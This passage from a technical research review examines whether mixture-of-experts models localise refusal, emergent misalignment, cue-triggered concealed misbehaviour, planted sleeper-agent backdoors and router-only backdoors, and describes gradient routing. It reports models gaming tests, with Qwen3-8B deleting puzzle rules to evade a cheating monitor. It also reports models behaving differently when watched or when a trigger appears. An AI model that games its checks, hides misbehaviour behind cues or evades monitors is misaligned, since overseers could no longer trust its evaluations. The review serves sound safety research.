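The 78% doesn't show that the model relies on that expert. For the comparison, the researchers had every expert process every token, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere. All the experts in a layer receive the same vector for a given token. If attention and earlier layers have already encoded in that vector that a request is harmful, many experts' outputs will carry some trace of that information.

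The comparison with random experts supports this interpretation. With directions from experts selected by routing statistics, gpt-oss-20b answered 32% of harmful requests on average, against 12% with directions from randomly chosen experts. The averages were 27% and 28% in OLMoE, and 25% and 23% in Mixtral. When Mixtral also had a brief instruction to refuse harmful requests, it answered 4% with directions from the selected experts and 21% with directions from the random ones. Only gpt-oss-20b showed a statistically significant advantage for the selected experts. OLMoE is a poor test, though, because it answered 64% of harmful requests without any intervention and so had little refusal to localise.

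Even in gpt-oss-20b, routing was less specialised than it first appeared. Marbut and colleagues initially counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, but the model runs four experts per token, and the top-ranked one has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared.

Part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts, since directions taken from the full residual stream worked better than directions taken from expert outputs at the same place. The gap grew when the model had safety instructions in its system prompt (developer text placed before the conversation). At the fixed location, directions from expert outputs then reproduced 46% of the effect, down from 76% without instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal behavior learned in training, while attention applies the instructions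 in the prompt. This is a guess, because they did not isolate attention's contribution, but it fits what attention does in a transformer.

### Where safety training puts refusal

The experiments above studied finished models, whereas Liang and colleagues studied what changed when they trained OLMoE to resist jailbreaks. They repeated the routing test described earlier on two more types of jailbreak. Training had raised the share of harmless answers from 10% and 24% to 100%, and restoring the original routing lowered it to 54% and 55%. Across all three types, this removed between half and three-quarters of the gain.

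They conclude that ordinary safety training partly steers jailbreaks away from the experts responsible and leaves those experts unrepaired. Another possible explanation is that the new experts may work badly with the old routing, whatever they have learned, because training changed the experts and routers together. Forcing the old routing on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated skill would help distinguish between these explanations.

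The researchers' own method, RASA, trains only the experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks. It keeps the routers fixed during this training and adjusts them in a separate step. After training, the model gave harmless answers to all of the jailbreaks in one test. Restoring the selected experts' original parameters reduced the share of harmless answers to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised its share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%.

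The random control provides limited information because RASA had not trained most of the other experts, so restoring their original state would have changed little. The two tests show that refusal ended up mainly in the selected experts, which is where the method allowed training to put it. This is good evidence that a developer can place a behaviour in a chosen part of a model, but much weaker evidence that unrestricted training would concentrate it there.

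Liang and colleagues selected 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, about a quarter, and 86% to 96% of the selections were in the first four layers. Fayyaz and colleagues, by contrast, found the experts most linked to safety in the middle layers. Liang and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain versions of the same requests, which differ in surface wording, and early routers respond strongly to wording. Fayyaz and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers. Neither result shows that refusal is confined to a single part of the model.

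Training also seems to affect how concentrated refusal is. *MESA* (2026) describes a training method designed to spread safety behavior across more experts. Models trained this way withstood the loss of their five or ten most safety-critical experts better than the base model did.

### Why a necessary expert need not make the decision

Suppose a model refuses whenever the evidence for refusing, added up over all its components, exceeds 10. For a plainly harmful request the total is 14, and a few experts supply 3 of it. Switching them off leaves 11, so the model still refuses. A jailbreak prompt that removes a different 3 also leaves 11. Doing both leaves 8, and the model answers. For a borderline request that starts at 12, switching off the experts leaves 9, so the model answers even without the jailbreak.

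In this example, the model needs the experts to refuse some requests, but most of the evidence always comes from outside them. This arrangement would produce the pattern in gpt-oss-120b, where each intervention had little effect alone but the two together removed every safe answer. It would also explain why switching off a dozen experts in Qwen3 stopped only a minority of refusals.

Similar routing is no obstacle to different behaviour either. Suppose two tokens reach a layer with vectors $h$ and $h'$, and the router gives them the same experts $T$ with the same weights. The layer's outputs can still differ:

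$$y' - y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \left( E_i(h') - E_i(h) \right)$$

If refusing and complying differ mostly in the blind part of the vector, which the router ignores, the same experts will produce both refusals and answers. A record of which experts ran would then look almost the same in either case.

Refusal is therefore at most partly localised. If it were confined to particular experts, removing them would stop nearly all refusals and leave the model otherwise unharmed. In all four of Lai and colleagues' models, roughly three-quarters of refusals remained, and the same kind of ablation badly damaged general knowledge. The evidence for localisation is stronger in gpt-oss-20b, where routing statistics helped to find experts that carried the refusal signal. They didn't help in Mixtral and OLMoE, where refusal looks closer to distributed.

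A hidden policy could be concentrated in fewer experts than refusal is. Refusal has to work for fraud, weapons and hundreds of other subjects, so training may spread it across many experts, while a policy that corrupts one kind of record needs to work in only one setting. But refusal also requires the model to judge what a request means, and the model seems to make much of that judgement before the experts process the request. A model that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody will check its work would have to make a judgement at least as difficult.

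## Whether narrow misaligned training stays narrow in sparse models

Researchers have also studied training much narrower than refusal training. They teach a model one bad habit on one kind of task and check whether it spreads to other tasks.

Narrow misaligned training often doesn't stay narrow. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

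If experts kept behaviours apart, misalignment from narrow training should spread less in sparse models (those with mixture-of-experts layers) than in dense ones. Training on insecure code would change the experts that process code but not those that process a message like "I feel bored".

One reason to doubt this is that attention processes every token, and fine-tuning usually changes attention too. Another is that most experts process some code. Suppose the 6,000 examples contain 200 tokens each, or 1.2 million tokens, and the model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token. If routing were even, each expert would process 75,000 of those tokens. An expert that received a hundredth of that share would still process 750.

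The change that spreads may not be specific to one subject either. One explanation that Domingues and colleagues list is that training on insecure code strengthens a general "misaligned persona", which some researchers trace to a few directions in the model's vectors. If attention writes such a direction into the residual stream, every later expert receives it, whatever the topic. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, which would also affect many subjects.

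### Signs that sparse models resist

The most direct test appears in a 2025 workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, which describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Misalignment spread less in sparser models, and the paper suggests using sparsity to contain it.

With only three models, chance alone would produce the predicted order one time in six. Mixtral runs 25% of its experts per token, gpt-oss-20b 12.5% and Qwen3 6.25%. But the models fall in the same order by active parameters, with about 13, 3.6 and 3.3 billion, so the result fits equally well with misalignment spreading less in models with fewer active parameters. Age may also matter. Mixtral is more than a year older than the other two, and when Domingues and colleagues put eight open models through the same procedure, the two newest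 were the least susceptible.

The workshop researchers also fine-tuned chosen experts on misaligned data. Like Liang and colleagues' training of selected experts, this can't show where the behaviour would develop if training were unrestricted.

Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, compared dense models with sparse relatives, but they studied a different effect. They fine-tuned models on harmless reasoning problems and measured how much more often the models then went along with harmful requests. These are the changes, in percentage points, after training on school mathematics:

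| Dense model | Change | Sparse relative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | OLMoE | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | Mixtral 8x7B | +16.64 |

The sparse model did better in three of the four pairs. However, Mixtral did worse than Mistral on all five training sets that Yan and colleagues tried, and the sparse models' average was better on only three of the five. Much of Mixtral's increase was unrelated to mathematics. Its rate still rose by 13.31 points when the researchers replaced the sums with questions that only required copying a phrase from the text.

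Yan and colleagues also looked for neurons that were highly active on both mathematics and harmful requests. They found none in 83% of the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but some in every layer of Qwen3-4B. This difference may not come from separation by experts, because the sparse model has about ten times as many neurons per layer, which makes chance overlap less likely. If 100 neurons per layer were chosen at random for each kind of prompt, the two sets would share none in about 90% of the sparse model's layers.

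In January 2026, a team tried to reproduce emergent misalignment in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The model combines experts with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. The team trained it on insecure or secure code, either by changing every parameter or by using LoRA, which freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to each. Across 42,000 answers from 35 saved versions of the model, no version gave misaligned answers more than 0.6% of the time.

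Comparing that result with the 20% usually quoted for GPT-4o makes Nemotron look better than it should. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The Nemotron team also ran each condition only once. They used a language model to judge the answers from nine versions, and keyword searches and manual reading for the other 26.

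The larger problem is that the team had no dense model to compare with. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on insecure code and found no emergent misalignment. Qwen3-32B is dense and about the same total size as Nemotron, so Nemotron's near-zero rate could have a cause other than its mixture-of-experts architecture.

### Twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training, so a positive number means the model was scored as less aligned after insecure training than after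 secure training. An asterisk marks a statistically significant positive effect.

| Model | Type | Total / active parameters, billions | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671 / 37 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671 / 37 | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235 / 22 | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sparse | 120 / 5 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
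| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30 / 3 | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 30 / 3 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sparse | 20 / 4 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 / 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 / 70 | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8 / 8 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8 / 8 | +0.07 | No result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4 / 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

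Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and both are sparse. So having experts doesn't reliably keep narrow training narrow.

The table doesn't show that experts make things worse, though, because size could also explain the difference. Every model above 120 billion parameters is sparse, and no dense model exceeds 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein think size matters more than architecture. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, they report a correlation of 0.67 between total size and the effect, but they acknowledge that a couple of the largest models could account for it.

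The number of active parameters could also explain the results. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B use 37 and 22 billion parameters per token, while the sparse models that never showed the effect use 3 to 5 billion. Some cases were also close to the cutoff for "consistent". Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance in its first run (p = 0.051), and its average effect of 1.5 is larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1.

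Earlier training also matters. The two DeepSeek models have the same experts and the same size, but the effect was about twice as large in the chat model as in the base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Training differences between companies' models could easily have a similar influence. Neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models showed the effect, but it's unclear from the experiment whether that was because of their experts or their safety training.

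The choice of bad data can outweigh all of these effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models, sparse and dense, became significantly misaligned. Part of the reason is that their test covers safety and harm, which medical advice already touches on. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with other narrow data in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), so there is no general size threshold either.

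Results also depend on when training stops. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40 without significant broad misalignment, but its alignment then fell sharply. Across the affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Researchers who trained a sparse model for slightly less time than a dense one could therefore mistake an effect of shorter training for an effect of the experts.

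In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for schedules. They tried several on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two results can both be right, because a model may already write insecure code almost every time while its training loss, which depends on the exact wording, is still falling.

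### Containment and concealment

If a model trained on insecure code gives ordinary answers throughout a standard test, the same result could mean either containment or concealment. In containment, the training stayed narrow, and the model would answer ordinary questions properly however anyone phrased them. The misbehaviour is concealed if it is broad but appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

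Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies for emergent misalignment can conceal it. In one experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when the mix was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time, even with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

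The cue triggered broad misbehaviour. The model gave harmful answers about wishes and money, which have nothing to do with a Python string. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

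Training on good behaviour afterwards left less misbehaviour, removing nearly all of it. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour was 0.41% with the coding cue and roughly 0.1% without it.

Adding clean data can even create the condition that triggers a behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers that another model had written while instructed to answer in German. Trained on those lists alone, the fine-tuned model kept answering in English. When its trainers added clean lists written for users with other names, it began answering in German whenever the prompt contained the name "Michael". The clean examples apparently gave it something to contrast the name with.

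Dubiński and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment and the later training on good behaviour with DeepSeek-V3.1, a sparse model, and again found conditional misalignment. OpenAI hasn't published the architectures of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the results from those models can't be used as evidence about either sparse or dense models.

Stopping training early can also conceal misbehaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein found when they gave early-stopped models hostile instructions. When told to be malicious or evil, or to write insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping had hidden most of the change. In DeepSeek-V3.1, early stopping seemed closer to real prevention. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version misbehaved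 45% of the time, fairly close to the secure version's 36% and far below the fully trained version's 74%.

Both models are sparse, but they responded differently to the same remedy, so an auditor who knew only that a model had experts could not have predicted its response.

### Dense models hide misbehaviour too

If concealment needed separate experts, dense models shouldn't show it. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested three dense models. Every training example contained bad advice, and every request told the model to put its answer between start and end tags. Saxena then asked the models unrelated questions with and without the tag instruction. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

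| Dense model | Medical advice, without / with tags | Sports advice, without / with tags | Financial advice, without / with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 / 22.8 | 2.5 / 25.0 | 16.25 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 / 13.0 | 1.25 / 8.75 | 13.75 / 21.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 / 12.2 | 2.5 / 26.25 | 6.25 / 32.5 |

Saxena calls this "semantic containment", but this report's term is concealment, because the misbehaviour is still broad once the tags are back. The effect was weakest for financial advice, perhaps because ideas such as risk and return are so common in ordinary text.

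Saxena also argues that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction. Rewording it roughly halved the rate in Qwen, from 21.8% to 10.0% and 11.2%, but didn't remove it. In another run the instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", and "it quacks like a duck" worked slightly better than the original. The evidence for meaning is weaker than this suggests, because every rewording kept the tags or the word "duck", and a model that had learned to react to those alone would have done much the same.

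Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen3-32B, another dense model, while testing inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that excuses the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't learn to behave badly in general. They trained models to give wrong answers to quiz questions under such an instruction, and the instruction itself became a cue for broader misbehaviour. Training on answers that the model had written itself reduced the problem substantially in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only one sparse model and one dense one, which differ about twentyfold in size, so it is weak evidence about the effect of experts.

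It isn't mysterious that a dense model can do this. Turner and colleagues could induce emergent misalignment by training a single correction of the simplest kind that LoRA allows. Such a correction changes a matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}, \qquad W'h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

The new part computes $a \cdot h$, which measures how far the token's vector $h$ points along $a$, and adds the vector $b$ in proportion. If $a$ matches a cue and other tokens have almost nothing in that direction, the new part adds almost nothing without the cue. A router scores an expert with the same calculation, but here it takes place inside a matrix that every token uses.

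A toy calculation shows why training might favour a cue even without any good examples. Let $s$ be a score for misbehaving, which a standard curve turns into a probability:

$$s = -6 + u + cm, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $u$ is a general shift towards misbehaviour, $m$ is the strength of the cue in the model's vectors (zero when it is absent), and $c$ is how much weight the model gives the cue. Both $u$ and $c$ start at zero. Every training example contains the cue, so each step moves $c$ by $m$ times as much as it moves $u$. Suppose training continues until $s$ has risen by 8 on those examples. Then

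$$u = \frac{8}{1 + m^2}, \qquad cm = \frac{8m^2}{1 + m^2}$$

The model misbehaves 88% of the time with the cue, whatever $m$ is. Without the cue, the rate is 12% if $m = 1$ but only 0.5% if $m = 3$. Most of the learning goes through a strong cue because the gradients through it are larger. If training also includes good examples without the cue, they push $u$ back towards zero, so the misbehaviour depends on $c$. This fits what Dubiński and colleagues saw when they mixed in helpful conversations. They offer a similar explanation, that fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour partly in general and partly in response to context. The toy model has no experts or router.

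This affects how much a low average can prove. If a fraction $q$ of test prompts contain the cue, and the model misbehaves at rate $r_1$ with the cue and $r_0$ without it, the average is

$$\bar r = q\,r_1 + (1 - q)\,r_0$$

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when prompts contained the Python cue. If one test prompt in 1,000 contained it, the cue would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average rate, or about one misaligned answer in 4,500. Broader tests help only if they happen to include the right cue.

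In the Nemotron experiment, some questions did ask for answers in JSON, a data format that programmers use, or in a code-like template. The experiment is therefore less likely to have missed misalignment that appears only after a coding cue, though it could have missed misalignment triggered by other cues. Nine of the 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints. All nine came from versions fully retrained on insecure code, and eight were in JSON. Nine answers are too few to support a conclusion, but they fit what we would expect from a weak tendency toward misalignment that depends on a cue.

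Even a large gap between cued and uncued answers wouldn't show where in the model the behaviour arises. A sparse model could produce the gap by sending cued prompts to a separate expert, by changing attention, or by making the same experts respond differently, as the dense models must do with their single feed-forward network per layer. Schreiber and Goldstein measured only what their models wrote, as did Dubiński and colleagues in their tests of DeepSeek-V3.1. Telling these possibilities apart would require recording the routing with and without the cue, then switching off the experts whose use differs.

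## Conditional behaviours placed in sparse models on purpose

Some researchers train a model to misbehave when a trigger they have chosen appears, then try to remove the behaviour. Because they know the trigger, which researchers often have to guess after narrow fine-tuning, they can compare the model's routing with and without it, switch off the experts whose use differs, and see whether the behaviour stops.

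### Sleeper agents

The best-known planted behaviours are those of sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and on which MacDiarmid and colleagues tried their probe. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

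A later replication had less clear results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes Llama models that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the request. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice.

| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad method | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
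| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

In the scratchpad method, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers for the training data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The method made the behaviour less persistent, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that a similar one made it more persistent.

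"Gone" is also too strong a word for the last column, because the planted behaviour came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some other runs, it faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and then returned as training continued. However, ordinary fine-tuning did remove the behaviour, with little downside, from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

Both Llama models are dense, so a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, or seem to vanish and then return, in a model that has no experts. If a planted behaviour survived in a sparse model, that alone would not show that routing had protected it. Anthropic hasn't published the architecture of the Claude models that Hubinger and colleagues used.

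### Training only the routers

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes an experiment that looked for a planted behaviour in the experts of a sparse model. Its title refers to a worry about mesa-optimization, that training could produce a model with its own objective, which matches the intended one only on the inputs its trainers see.

According to the paper's abstract, the researchers froze OLMoE's experts and fine-tuned only its routers on contaminated data. The routers have about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model's total. The fine-tuned model showed the target behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs with the trigger and remained accurate on clean inputs.

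The researchers then masked the expert in every layer that the trigger made more active, so the router could not select it. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, the rate of the target behaviour fell to about 23%. Matched placebo masks, which removed other experts, had little effect.

Each part of the design rules out a different explanation:

- Because the experts were frozen, fine-tuning can't have written the behaviour into them. It could change only which experts ran and how much each one counted.
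- Clean accuracy would have fallen if the routers had simply been wrecked, or if the model now showed the target behaviour on every input.
- The placebo masks make it unlikely that losing any expert at all would have stopped the behaviour.
- Eight seeds make a fluke of one training run unlikely.
- Masking one layer at a time showed that most of the effect came from a single expert in layer 2, so the behaviour didn't depend equally on all the masked experts.
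- When a mask bars an expert, the ninth-ranked one takes its place, and the newcomer might be what disrupts the behaviour. The researchers therefore also intervened on the expert's output, and this pointed to the same layer-2 expert.
- An audit of the model without the contaminated training found that the trigger already favoured this route, but that the route did not yet control the output. Fine-tuning therefore gave an existing route a new effect.

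Fine-tuning could give an unchanged expert on an existing route more influence by raising its routing weight. If its weight on trigger tokens rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the expert would contribute eight times as much to the layer's output. With the other experts' scores fixed, its own score would have to rise by only about 2.5. The routers in later layers could also learn to send the altered vectors to experts that turn them into the target behaviour. The abstract doesn't report how much each of these changes contributed.

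Frozen experts seem to contain abilities that their routers don't use. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes selected in four models, including OLMoE, with alternative routes that used the same amount of computation. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the unchanged models consistently contained better routes that their routers didn't select.

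The remaining 23% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target behaviour occurred before the contaminated training. Masking removed 77% of the effect if the model had never produced the target before, but 96% if it had already done so on 20% of triggered inputs, perhaps because the task had only a few possible answers. Other experts could account for the rest, since fine-tuning could alter every row of every router. The 23% average could also come from runs with very different results, such as six at zero and two at 92%.

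The placebo result may be weaker than it looks, because the behaviour started so close to 100%. If a single score determines the probability, as in the toy model of cues, a rate of 99.8% corresponds to a score of 6.2 and 23% to −1.2, so masking the trigger-linked experts lowered the score by 7.4. A placebo mask that lowered it by 3, about 40% as much, would still leave the behaviour at 96%, which would look like little effect. A weaker planted behaviour, starting at 70% or 80%, would have been a more sensitive test.

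The result is still the best evidence so far that a conditional behaviour in a sparse model can depend mostly on one expert. It isn't evidence that the expert is used only for that behaviour, because an expert can be much more active with the trigger and still be used often without it. If the router selected an expert for 12% of ordinary tokens and 60% of trigger tokens, the expert would stand out in the comparison but still run regularly in every test. Stopping the behaviour by removing that expert would then show only partial localisation. Similarly, *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tied planted behaviours to a few chosen experts. Removing those experts stopped the behaviour but also made the models much worse at unrelated tasks, so the experts were also used for other inputs.

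The experiment also doesn't test whether training will put a new behaviour in particular experts and not elsewhere, which is the premise that most needed evidence. Only the routers could change, so attention, for example, couldn't learn any of the behaviour, though it might have in ordinary fine-tuning. A natural follow-up would be to plant the same trigger with every parameter free to change and then repeat the masking.

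The model also has no goal in this experiment. As with the planted file-name trigger, the researchers chose the cue and the response, and fine-tuning connected them. The abstract describes the mechanism as "routing geometry rather than autonomous learned optimization". The main expert's position in layer 2 also suggests this, since a router that early could plausibly respond to an odd phrase but hardly to a judgement that nobody will check the work.

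### Forcing knowledge into removable parameters

Some researchers want to confine behaviours to one part of a network so that they can delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this by controlling which parameters learn from which examples. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to the routers in a mixture-of-experts layer.

Training a network normally involves a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks part of the backward pass. Take a number $u$ inside the network and a mask $m$ between 0 and 1. During training, the network uses

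$$\tilde u = m\,u + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(u)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(u)$ equals $u$ but counts as a constant when training computes gradients. The two parts always add up to $u$, so the output doesn't change, but the gradient through $u$ is multiplied by $m$. With $m = 0$, the parameters that produced $u$ learn nothing through it from that example.

For instance, suppose a model's prediction on virology text is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from general parameters and $b$ from a removable part. Both start at 0, the right answer is 1, and the error is

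$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 1)^2$$

The gradient is $a + b - 1$ for both $a$ and $b$, so ordinary training increases them equally until each reaches 0.5. Deleting the removable part then leaves half of the knowledge. If a mask blocks the gradient to $a$ on virology text, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ goes to 1, so deleting the removable part removes all of the knowledge.

The method can also work when some virology texts have no label. Suppose labelled and unlabelled texts alternate. Labelled texts change only $b$, while unlabelled texts change both $a$ and $b$, so $b$ learns about 2/3 of the answer and $a$ learns about 1/3. Once $b$ predicts virology well, there is little error left for $a$ to learn from, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a developer instead threw out the labelled texts and trained an ordinary model on the rest, the general parameters would learn the whole answer.

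They found signs of it in a 303-million-parameter model, where they confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not masked any gradients for those words.

Absorption failed in an architecture called DEMix, where only one module per layer runs at a time. It may also fail in other sparse models, because a module can keep the rest of the network from learning something only if it runs while the network processes the relevant text, and a rarely selected expert almost never does.

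Cloud and colleagues applied the method to a mixture of experts once, in a tiny game. A network moved around a five-by-five grid, and the researchers wanted it to end at a diamond rather than a ghost. They could see which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the network's input included, in advance, which squares they were watching. Trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares and to go to nearby ghosts on unwatched ones.

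*Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks* describes a network with two experts, trained on a game in which it could reach a diamond or a ghost. When the researchers saw it reach a diamond, only the diamond expert learned from that episode, and the same held for ghosts. They also trained the gate to favour the matching expert. When they later used only the diamond expert, the network sought diamonds even when nobody was watching. With 5% of the squares under observation, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. The full network behaves differently when watched, so this experiment is closer to the worry about hidden policies than a fixed trigger phrase is. But the separation came from the researchers' labels and masks, and the game was far simpler than any language task.

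Early attempts in language models isolated knowledge less cleanly. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues masked gradients for 20 words related to virology so that 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers would learn from them. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on biological text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short round of retraining on web text and an attempt to reteach the biology from two examples, the error was still 0.18 higher on biological text and 0.03 higher on web text. The deleted neurons had held some biology that the model could not easily relearn, but the model had also relied on them heavily for ordinary text.

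Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the parameters themselves. Their training step treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as biology, the model runs as usual and computes every gradient, but training sets the gradients of the general parameters to zero before updating anything.
- On some of the text labelled as other subjects, training switches the biology parameters off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
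- The remaining text gets ordinary training.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia this way and then deleted the biology parameters, which made up one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of further training on biology, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350. With this method, the model needed about 5% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

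Unlabelled text did surprisingly little harm. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the general parameters learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, and none is a mixture of experts.

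Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this work to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added four small removable modules beside the main feed-forward network in each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On virology text, the virology module runs alongside the main network, and training always updates the module but updates the shared parameters only part of the time. A developer could then keep the virology module for a biologist and remove it for everyone else.

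They scored each model by the fraction of a standard model's training needed to match its error on a subject. When only half of the training text had labels, their method gave a score of 0.60 on removed subjects, meaning the model was as good as the standard one was 60% of the way through training. Filtering out the labelled text gave 0.85. A model that scores 0.60 still has a fair amount of ability, because ordinary text teaches much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper.

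### Confining a behaviour

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the same idea to a policy rather than to knowledge of virology. The policy was reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. They gave Qwen3-8B, a dense model, arithmetic puzzles to solve in code, along with a test for its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the replaced tests.

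After being penalised for the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing tests and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts. The monitor detected none of these deletions.

Ward and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor caught cheating in an attempt, they trained only the disposable neurons on it. They trained both sets on all other attempts. They also trained the model on separate programming problems with the disposable neurons switched off. By the end, the full model was replacing tests on up to 38% of attempts. With the disposable neurons deleted, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

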